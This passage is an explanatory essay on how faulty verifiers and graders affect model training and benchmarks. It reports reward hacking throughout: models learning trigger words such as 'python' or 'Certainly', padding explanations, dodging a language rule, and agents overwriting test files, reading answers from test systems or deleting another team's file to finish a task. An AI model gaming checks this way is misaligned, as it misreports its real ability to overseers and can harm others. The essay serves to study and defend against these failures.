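More generally, if f is the false-positive rate and g is the false-negative rate, the chance of passing is

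f × (1 − c) + (1 − g) × c = f + (1 − f − g) × c

Statisticians call 1 − f − g Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, uses this formula to explain how errors affect training. The constant f cancels when the training program calculates advantages, leaving the difference between right and wrong answers multiplied by J.

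### Random errors mostly slow learning down

The formula assumes that errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing in the response except whether it is right. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect GRPO, a common training method. GRPO compares several responses to the same question and divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of their scores. In the simplest case, the probability c of a right answer changes at a rate proportional to

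(J/σ) × c² × (1 − c)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. Only J can be negative, so it alone sets the direction. If J is above 0, the model learns to give right answers. If J is below 0, its accuracy collapses, and if J is exactly 0, its accuracy only drifts.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt before training. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

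| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time, although Rad and colleagues tried only one negative value. Under their theory, any run with J above 0 will eventually reach the same accuracy as a run without errors. The noisier runs were still behind when training stopped, and the researchers don't claim to know where they would have ended. Catching up could take very long, because the theory predicts that once most answers are right, training ten times longer cuts the remaining errors to a hundredth with a perfect verifier, but only to a tenth if there are false negatives.

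The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. For a question that the model gets right 13% of the time, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so by the formula the model learns more than twice as fast with false negatives. For a question it gets right 80% of the time, σ is 0.43 with only false negatives and 0.24 with only false positives, so false positives do less damage. This may explain why studies disagree about which error is worse. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on school mathematics in which random false negatives did more harm. That fits the formula if the model was already right most of the time.

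### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors depend on features of the response, such as its format or a particular word, so training can change how often they occur. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added random and systematic errors to a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can calculate the right answers, they could track the models' true accuracy while training them on the faulty verdicts.

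They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, using 64 new sums per step and four responses to each sum. They then tested each model on 500 further sums, with 16 attempts at each. The results, rounded to whole percentages, were:

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84% | 80% |
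| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85% | 93% |
| Passes any answer within 10% of the right one | 69% | 54% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

Before training, Qwen answered correctly about 21% of the time and OLMo 16%. Most of the improvement from training remained when the errors were random. Most of it also remained when the false negatives were tied to the formula marker, because the models stopped using the marker and then learned normally.

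The systematic false positives did far more damage. When near misses passed, almost every response was passing by about step 50, leaving the models little to learn from. In the "Certainly" case, Qwen learned to put the word before mostly sound working, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

The word "python" earned a pass as reliably as the other word, but with it the models learned to write something that looked like code and then invent its output. In one example, the invented result was about −33.05, although the right answer was 79.637. Answers like this left Qwen's accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it trained with a correct verifier.

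Training learns to exploit systematic errors in a response's favour that the model can trigger often enough for training to reinforce them. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the same fault had no effect on it. The main pattern recurred across three random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

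### Which triggers do damage?

Egashira and colleagues measure how a trigger relates to real success by its conditional advantage. Let A*(y) be the advantage that response y would have under a correct verifier. If n responses contain the trigger t, its conditional advantage is

C(t) = (1/n) × Σ A*(y)

where the sum covers only those n responses. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are right more often than average, and a negative value means that they are right less often.

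To see how this affects training, the researchers trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a verifier that passed any response containing a certain three-word phrase. The untrained model used each phrase in 5–15% of its responses. Four of the runs illustrate the range of outcomes:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
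| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

With "reason step by", the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of solving the sum. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and disappeared before doing harm. The two phrases with positive values came from ordinary explanations of addition. The model still gave many right answers while using them, but it stopped improving because the verifier passed everything.

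Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the starting frequency. This product is a reasonable shorthand for how strongly a trigger pulls the model towards or away from right answers, but it doesn't rank the phrases by damage. In the order of the table, the four products are −0.017, −0.008, 0.033 and 0.011. The product for "Let me verify" falls between that of the phrase that destroyed the model's accuracy and those of the two that held it back, yet "Let me verify" did almost no damage. Egashira and colleagues themselves treat frequency and conditional advantage as two separate factors.

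"Let me verify" died out even though every response containing it passed. Rad and colleagues find, as Geodesic did for motives, that when several kinds of right answer earn the same reward, the kind that is most common at the start replaces the others. As OLMo improved at arithmetic, it gave more right answers without the phrase. These passed too, and may have replaced the responses that contained it.

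A trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a correct verifier. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy began to fall and then recovered after about step 100.

Gupta and Joshi say the half-working trigger failed because its conditional advantage was low. But conditional advantage is calculated with the correct verifier, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. Comparing average rewards explains the results better. If answers with invented code are nearly always wrong, they earn about 0.5 when the trigger works half the time. Working through the sum earns more once the model gets over half its sums right. When the trigger works 80% of the time, accuracy has to exceed 80%, which Qwen can barely do.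 When it always works, working through the sum never earns more. The half-working trigger did earn more at the start, when accuracy was about 20%, so the models must have improved at arithmetic before the trigger could spread.

### Why J misses the danger

J compares right answers with wrong ones, but a model can change how it answers more easily than it can become more accurate. Suppose a model writes code in 5% of its responses, and these are always wrong but always pass the verifier. In the other 95% it works through the sum and is right 21% of the time, and the verifier judges all of these correctly. Then 80% of all responses are wrong, and about 6% of the wrong ones pass, so J is 0.94.

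Random errors at this rate would hardly slow learning. But here, writing code earns 1 on average and working through the sum earns 0.21, so training favours code. As code spreads, the false-positive rate rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0. Because the verifier never rejects a right answer, J can't become negative, even as accuracy drops to zero. Someone who kept measuring J would see it fall only once the exploit had begun to spread.

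Two further experiments by Egashira and colleagues show that a verifier's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to the results. In one, they halved the range accepted by the verifier that passed near misses, so that it passed them only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, apparently because it pulled the model's answers in one direction.

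In the other, the verifier marked every correct answer written in English as wrong. J started close to 0, which would mean almost no learning if the errors were random. Both models still improved by getting around the rule. Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

Verifiers in real use also make systematic errors. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four that check mathematical answers. One of them passed every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. It allowed a tolerance of 0.01%, which is at least 1 for numbers that large. Its average pass rate for off-by-one answers was 16%, which doesn't show that the errors were all on large numbers. Xin didn't train any models, but Egashira and colleagues tried a tolerance of the same size with their instruction-trained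 Qwen model. The model's accuracy levelled off, and with wider tolerances it collapsed.

### What happened with naturally weak tests

Planted errors show what can happen, but not how often real faults behave this way. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults already present in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and a later project, MBPP+, added about a hundred more per task. Some wrong programs pass the original tests but fail the new ones.

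Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of these tasks for 400 steps. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, and in the other if it passed the added tests. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds. Zhang then scored both sets of models on 292 tasks they hadn't trained on, using only the added tests. Zhang preregistered the study's main questions and criteria before collecting the data.

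The weak tests raised the average training reward by 8.37 points, but on the new tasks the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points would count as small. Both sets of models improved slightly during training, so the similar results don't come from a failure to learn.

Most of the extra reward therefore had no visible effect on what the models could do elsewhere. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the added tests and found that about 48% had real bugs (95% interval 36% to 61%). The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs, different conventions or time limits. The estimated share with bugs had been 69% under an earlier version of the rules for classifying failures. In two other model families, the shares were 45% and 63%.

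The training rewarded wrong code in a way that could have taught the models to produce it. In about 12% of the groups of responses with at least one pass, every program that passed the weak tests failed the added ones, so those wrong programs received all the reinforcement for that task. Yet their share of the rewards didn't grow detectably in any of the three families. Zhang ran two of the families for 800 steps and still found no detectable growth, although only one had enough data to rule out a modest rise.

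Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the models already made. Untrained copies produced the same kinds of wrong output on the tasks with the most false positives. The 55 buggy programs rewarded on the task with the most false positives were all different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. Zhang also predicted where false positives would occur by drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests. The share of programs that passed only the weak tests had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among that task's rewards during training.

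This result may be explained by the fact that a missing test on one task rewards a particular mistake, which may be useless on the next. In the "python" experiment, by contrast, the word "python" earned a reward on every sum, so practice on each one strengthened the same habit.

Zhang's result applies to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and, in the main experiment, 400 training steps. A larger model might learn what many weak tests have in common, or a longer task might allow a shortcut that a short function doesn't. The study also couldn't reliably detect differences between 0.2 and 1.5 points. In the first model family, training with the weak tests seemed to lower scores by 1.6 points on new tasks whose original tests were also weak, but in the second family the difference was in the opposite direction.

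### A fault that pays on every question

Arunkumar and colleagues describe a fault that earns reward on every input and needs no secret word. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The explanation had to cite the facts about the request that had affected the decision, such as the user's role, and a program could calculate exactly which facts those were.

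One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision. A sufficient set of facts stays sufficient when irrelevant ones are added, so the model learned to cite more irrelevant facts. In one late response it cited eight facts when three would have been enough. The verifier's average score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

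A second verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision, which the model nearly always did. In 137 of the 150 training steps, every response got the same score, so the model learned nothing. This verifier was useless for improving explanations, but it did not reward padding them.

Before training, the researchers estimated each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true scores differ, counting a tie as half an error. The verifier that the model exploited, which rewarded padding, had the lowest selection error of the three, at 0.21. The error was 0.31 for a verifier that misread each citation at random 30% of the time and 0.50 for the one that checked only the decision. To predict the kind of failure, the researchers also had to consider whether a verifier tended to overrate explanations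 and how often it gave every response the same score.

In ten repetitions with various models and settings, training with the padding verifier always produced a lower true score than exact training. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of the repetitions, but its size varied too much to predict.

### How strong is the evidence?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether a model can find and reproduce it. The experiments above and several others in their survey support this. For example, some language-model verifiers pass empty answers, and models trained against them have collapsed into giving empty answers.

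The survey also describes systematic errors that a model can't exploit. If an answer key contains mistakes the model tends to make, training rewards those mistakes, but the model can't use them to pass other questions. In one set of experiments, such keys lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These losses grew steadily with the error rate, whereas a trigger can ruin a model even if it is uncommon at first.

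Even for random errors, J isn't always a reliable guide. With the verdicts reversed for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was higher, at 0.4. Another Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from rewards unrelated to its answers (J = 0), compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that many of the questions were already in the model's training data, and another is that the training method strengthened useful behaviours it already had.

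The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results came from a single run. The survey found no training studies of agents that work through long tasks. The general distinction between random and exploitable errors has good support, but nobody can yet use it to predict how much accuracy a new model will lose when trained with a particular verifier.

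Using a correct verifier at only some steps doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to the survey, Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step was enough to keep accuracy from levelling off early. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### Searching harder makes rare errors common

In the cases so far, the model learns an exploit gradually, but a developer can also find one at once by generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. Suppose the model produces a worthless response with probability 0.001, and the reward model scores it above everything else. Best-of-n then selects that response whenever it appears among the n samples. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 samples and 63%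 for 1,000.

Such a rare response has little influence on a policy-gradient step, but best-of-n selection ignores how rare a response is once it has been sampled. To see the effect on quality, suppose that all the other responses have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model scores them perfectly. The worthless response has a true value of 0 and a score of 2. The averages for the selected response are then:

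| Number of samples | Chance that the bad response wins | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |

The score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at about 30 samples and then falls. The reward model is right about 99.9% of responses throughout, so a developer who planned to choose from 1,000 wouldn't discover the problem by checking its accuracy on ordinary samples.

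Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by optimising against one learned reward model and measuring the results with another that stood in for the true reward. Later work has added cases where the true score is known exactly, such as the sums and the access-control decisions. It has also clarified which part of the problem comes from selection alone. Zhang cites a 2026 experiment in which choosing the best of several responses from an unchanged model reproduced the inflated scores of a model trained against an AI judge.

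With a verifier that only passes or fails responses, more samples can't make one false positive outscore a right answer, but they don't remove the false positives either. Suppose a developer keeps sampling until a response passes. The probability that this response is right is

c × (1 − g) / [c × (1 − g) + (1 − c) × f]

With f = 0.05 and no false negatives, 83% of passing responses are right if the model is right 20% of the time, but only 17% are if it is right 1% of the time. The verifier is therefore much less useful on hard questions, and drawing more samples doesn't help, because the developer can't tell which passing responses are right. The false-positive rate can also rise as models improve. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier that couldn't see the right answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's mistakes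 were more convincing.

A developer can use the same kind of search to find faults before training does. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends feeding a verifier many unusual inputs and comparing its verdicts with those of a stricter version. In its controlled tests on mathematics, code and structured commands to software tools, both direct search and simple reinforcement learning found wrong outputs that received high rewards because of realistic bugs.

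## When does a faulty test item undermine a benchmark?

People use benchmarks to rank systems, to estimate how often a system succeeds, and as targets when developing a new one. Suppose one task in a 500-task coding benchmark passes every program, right or wrong. The fault can turn a one-task lead into a tie or break a tie, but it can't reverse the order of two systems. It raises an estimated success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the standard error for a score of 70% is about 2 points. A developer who targets the benchmark also gains at most 0.2 points by exploiting the task.

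A fault in the software that grades every task can do far more damage than a fault in one task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a fault in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The test files are in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite them without the password. If it replaces them with a test that only checks whether 1 equals 1, it scores 100% without doing any of the jobs.

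### When do scoring errors change a ranking?

Suppose two systems truly succeed on 60% and 70% of tasks, and the grader randomly passes 5% of failures and fails 5% of successes. The earlier formula for a verifier's pass rate gives each system a score of 0.05 + 0.9 × its true success rate, or 59% and 68%. The systems stay in the same order because the same formula applies to both. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, so detecting it takes about a quarter more tasks.

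Now suppose the weaker system exploits a flaw in the grading that passes 40% of its failures. It scores 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 73% and overtakes the stronger one.

| System | True rate | Random errors only | Weaker system uses the hole | Both use the hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 59% | 73% | 73% |
| Stronger | 70% | 68% | 68% | 78.5% |

If both systems use the hole equally, the benchmark still ranks them correctly but badly overestimates how often they succeed. If only the weaker one uses it, the order reverses once the hole lets more than 27.5% of that system's failures pass. To show that a ranking is wrong, a critic therefore needs evidence that the errors favour one system by enough to close the gap, which a list of faulty items doesn't provide.

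An average can also hide many errors. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, audited 135 tasks and then regraded a fixed set of programs with the corrected tests. The verdict changed in 170 of 1,890 cases, or 9%. But 83 passes became failures and 87 failures became passes, so the overall pass rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The errors could still have favoured some systems over others, even though they nearly cancelled out overall.

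### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench tests agents that deal with customers' requests. It grades many tasks by comparing the company's database at the end with the state it should be in. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

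This single agent is a counterexample to the claim that a higher score means a more capable agent. It can't look up a booking or apply a ticket rule, whereas the GPT-4o agent can do some of this work, so we know without any grader which is more capable. The benchmark ranks them in the opposite order. A single mislabelled task isn't such a counterexample, because the benchmark can still rank two systems correctly over the whole set of tasks.

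The verdicts on the impossible tasks may all be correct, since the database should stay the same. But the ranking can be wrong even if no item is mislabelled, as it can when accuracy scores reward guessing.

The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the GPT-4o agent might have come out slightly ahead on a different set. The score would still be a poor estimate of ability, because an agent that can do nothing should score close to zero. The case doesn't show that the benchmark misranks any two agents that both try to help, but it suggests this could happen if one gives up more easily, since that agent will do well on the impossible tasks. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would reveal this. The empty agent would get 0% on the possible tasks and 100% on the impossible ones.

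Zhu and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks. They checked whether an agent could complete a task only if it had the ability the task was meant to test, and whether a passing score meant the agent had completed the task. Seven benchmarks failed the first check and seven failed the second. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

Faulty tests can make scores too high or too low. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts, and overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, underestimated one agent's success rate on browser tasks by 28 percentage points because 13 of the 46 tasks had broken when real websites changed. Such broken tasks lower capable agents' scores most, since weak agents would have failed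 them anyway.

### How developers now check for empty success

Some developers now run a do-nothing agent before they publish a benchmark. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, tested one on tasks with simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent used no tools, gave the same uninformative reply every time, and passed 0 of 397 tasks. Every reference solution uses at least three different tools, and an attempt must pass every check that applies to the task. The checks can cover the final state of the services, the agent's report to the user, and whether the agent followed instructions.

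A score of zero for this agent rules out only the simplest fault. Human reviewers checked 200 ordinary attempts and found that mistakes by the language-model judges had changed eight outcomes. Correcting them would turn six successes into failures and two failures into successes, lowering the success rate from 44% to 42%. That error is too small to cast doubt on the 17.6-point gap between the best model overall (70.0%) and the best openly released model (52.4%), but it could matter for two systems a point apart if the mistakes favoured one of them.

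Testing a grader with a do-nothing agent can miss many of its faults. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Doing nothing still earned full marks on 23 tasks. On another 33, the grader rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near miss, such as the reference solution with one step removed or one value slightly wrong. The grader rejected only about half of the near misses on these tasks.

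*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) uses a wider range of planted errors. In some runs the agent claims success but changes nothing, while in others it omits the last change, enters one wrong value or makes the last change twice. It also gives one task's verifier a correct run of a different task. A pass counts as a false positive only if an independent check confirms that the result was wrong.

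A program that takes a known shortcut can also show what a single task fails to measure. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a task in which agents had to write a fluid simulator. A 134-line program that simulated nothing got full marks by evaluating the exact solutions printed in the instructions and setting an error measure to zero. A high mark on this task therefore isn't evidence that a model can write a simulator, although the three strongest models did write real simulation code and may have deserved their marks.

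### Coding benchmarks that accept wrong patches

In many coding benchmarks, an agent gets a description of a problem in a real software project and writes a patch (a set of code changes), which is then tested. Zhang and colleagues checked the tests of one such benchmark, DeepSWE, by removing one block of changes at a time from each reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks.

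This is good evidence that the tests have gaps, though a missing block doesn't always affect how a program behaves. When the researchers removed single lines instead, patches got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of these the missing line was only a comment or documentation. The audit also doesn't show how often agents submit patches that benefit from the gaps.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, addressed that question with patches that agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. They had a language model write new tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, and more tests to reject them. One original test checked a function only with text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

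The top 30 agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The table gives the results for four of the leading agents, with their ranks in brackets. It also includes an earlier project, UTBoost, which had strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks.

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% (1) | 77.8% (1) | 62.2% (5) |
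| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% (2) | 76.8% (2) | 65.4% (1) |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% (3) | 75.6% (5) | 61.2% (8) |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% (4) | 76.2% (3) | 63.8% (3) |

Agents lost 14.6 points on average, but the ranking changed because some lost more than others. TRAE originally led live-SWE-agent by 1.4 points, but it lost 16.6 points while live-SWE-agent lost 12.0, so live-SWE-agent moved ahead.

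*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that all 30 agents changed rank, but many of them had almost the same score, so small changes in score could reorder them. The top five were originally within 12 tasks of one another, and UTBoost's few corrections were enough to move the third-placed agent to fifth. The fall in absolute scores is stronger evidence of a problem than the number of rank changes.

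The new tests can also be wrong. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that required particular behaviour found in the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests, but the number of rejected patches still depends on whether the remaining tests are fair. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies with lower figures. In one, 12.75% of 251 patches by a single agent were wrong but passed. In the other, 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong. The studies covered different agents and used different methods, so the higher figure isn't necessarily an overestimate.

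Other audits look for tests that reject correct patches. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a revision that corrected 102 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. In 75 cases the tests were too narrow. Some required exact wording that the task never mentioned. A more extensive revision, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Some instructions contradicted the tests, and others gave away part of the solution.

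These counts are a good reason to repair the benchmark, but they don't by themselves show that it ranked systems wrongly. If a test requires wording that the task doesn't mention, nearly every agent may fail it, which lowers all the scores without favouring any agent. An instruction that reveals the solution could help weak agents more than strong ones and narrow the gap between them.

### Do some models exploit faults much more than others?

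In the worked example, the order reversed because only one system used the hole. Real models do differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results from the same test:

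| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes both tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The difference between the highest and lowest rates in the table is far too large to be chance, but the order of models with similar rates is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

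These rates don't tell us how much cheating raises scores on other benchmarks, which may offer fewer opportunities. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the effect on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate of 22 models was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files.

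Cheating raised some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. A model that solved 10% of the tasks but passed 50% would outrank one that solved 40% without cheating. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so the figures for individual models are rough.

The strictest instructions against cheating listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction will make a benchmark's loophole harmless, or that it will affect all models equally.

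Counts of cheating also depend on fallible checks. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' actions. AISI treats the counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

### BLEU and the difference between a sentence and a system

Translation researchers have argued for two decades about an automatic score that is often absurd on single sentences. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced it in *BLEU* (2002). It measures how much of a translation's wording also appears in a human reference translation:

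BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that match the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that match, and so on up to four-word sequences. B is below 1 if the translation is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is "The meeting has been postponed until next week". Two translations then score as follows:

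| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session was put off until next week | 4/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0 |
| The meeting has not been postponed until next week | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.60 |

The first translation is good but scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. The second reverses the meaning but scores 0.60. These two cases refute any claim that BLEU reliably judges individual sentences.

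Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. It adds up the matches over all the sentences before calculating the shares, and they argued that errors on individual sentences would average out. To test this, they compared five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for judges who also knew Chinese, the source language. But five sets are very few, and a high correlation is fairly easy to get when they range from poor machine translation to professional work.

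Averaging removes errors only if they don't consistently favour one system. Over 2,000 independent sentences, it reduces random noise by a factor of about 45, but a system that habitually uses good wording missing from the references loses points throughout the test set. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives an example from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation. The entry that human judges ranked first, which English speakers had helped to edit, came sixth on BLEU. The paper also reports that BLEU underrated a system based on hand-written rules compared with statistical systems. Unlike the sentence about the meeting, these comparisons are evidence against using BLEU to rank systems.

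Later studies only partly supported BLEU's defenders. Reiter reviewed 284 correlations from 34 papers in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018). He concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems during development, but not to assess individual texts or test scientific hypotheses. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that a few unusually bad systems could make BLEU's agreement with human judgement look much better than it was. A score can separate those systems from the rest and still be unreliable for comparing two good ones, which is what developers usually need to do.

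Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues therefore compared pairs of systems in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021). BLEU chose the same system as human judges in about 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. COMET, a score from a neural network trained on human ratings, did so in about 83%. BLEU is thus useful for comparing systems, but COMET is better.

WMT, the main annual translation competition, included the words "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of its 2022 study of automatic scores. Researchers now commonly use learned scores such as COMET, with human evaluation for important comparisons, and often also report BLEU so that readers can compare results with older work.

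Learned scores become less trustworthy when developers use them as targets. If a translation system uses COMET to choose among candidate translations, its COMET score rises more reliably than the quality of its translations. In 2024, WMT's organisers warned that their preliminary automatic ranking might favour systems that selected translations this way, and they based the official ranking on human judgements.

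## When is one bad case enough, even if the average is good?

Suppose an AI system earns its owner $1 each time it works, but once in every 10,000 uses it makes a mistake that costs $20,000. Its expected value per use is 0.9999 × $1 − 0.0001 × $20,000, or about −$1, so the owner would do better without it. Yet if a developer tests it 1,000 times, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no failure, in which case the average result is a gain of $1 per use.

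If one failure occurs, the test average is (999 − 20,000)/1,000 = −19, which is too low instead of too high. No set of 1,000 tests can give an average close to the true one of about −1. The result of a single use has a standard deviation of about 200, so it would take about 160,000 tests for the expected loss of 1 to equal two standard errors.

In the rain example, a forecaster could lose at most 1 point on a bad day, so a few hundred days were enough to show who was better. Here one failure cancels the gains from 20,000 successes. The system is worth using if it fails once in 40,000 uses but not if it fails once in 10,000, and a test of ordinary size is too small to distinguish these rates.

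### What a clean record shows

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A system with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.3%. At that failure rate, the system above would lose about 59 per use, so the test results are consistent with anything from a gain of 1 to a loss of 59. The developer would need 60,000 tests without a failure to bring the limit down to the break-even rate of one in 20,000.

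People sometimes wrongly use the limit as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators apply the rule to side effects that first appear after a drug goes on sale. If nobody in a trial of 600 people had the side effect, the rule gives a limit of 0.5%. Listing the side effect at that frequency could greatly exaggerate the risk, which might be as low as one in a million.

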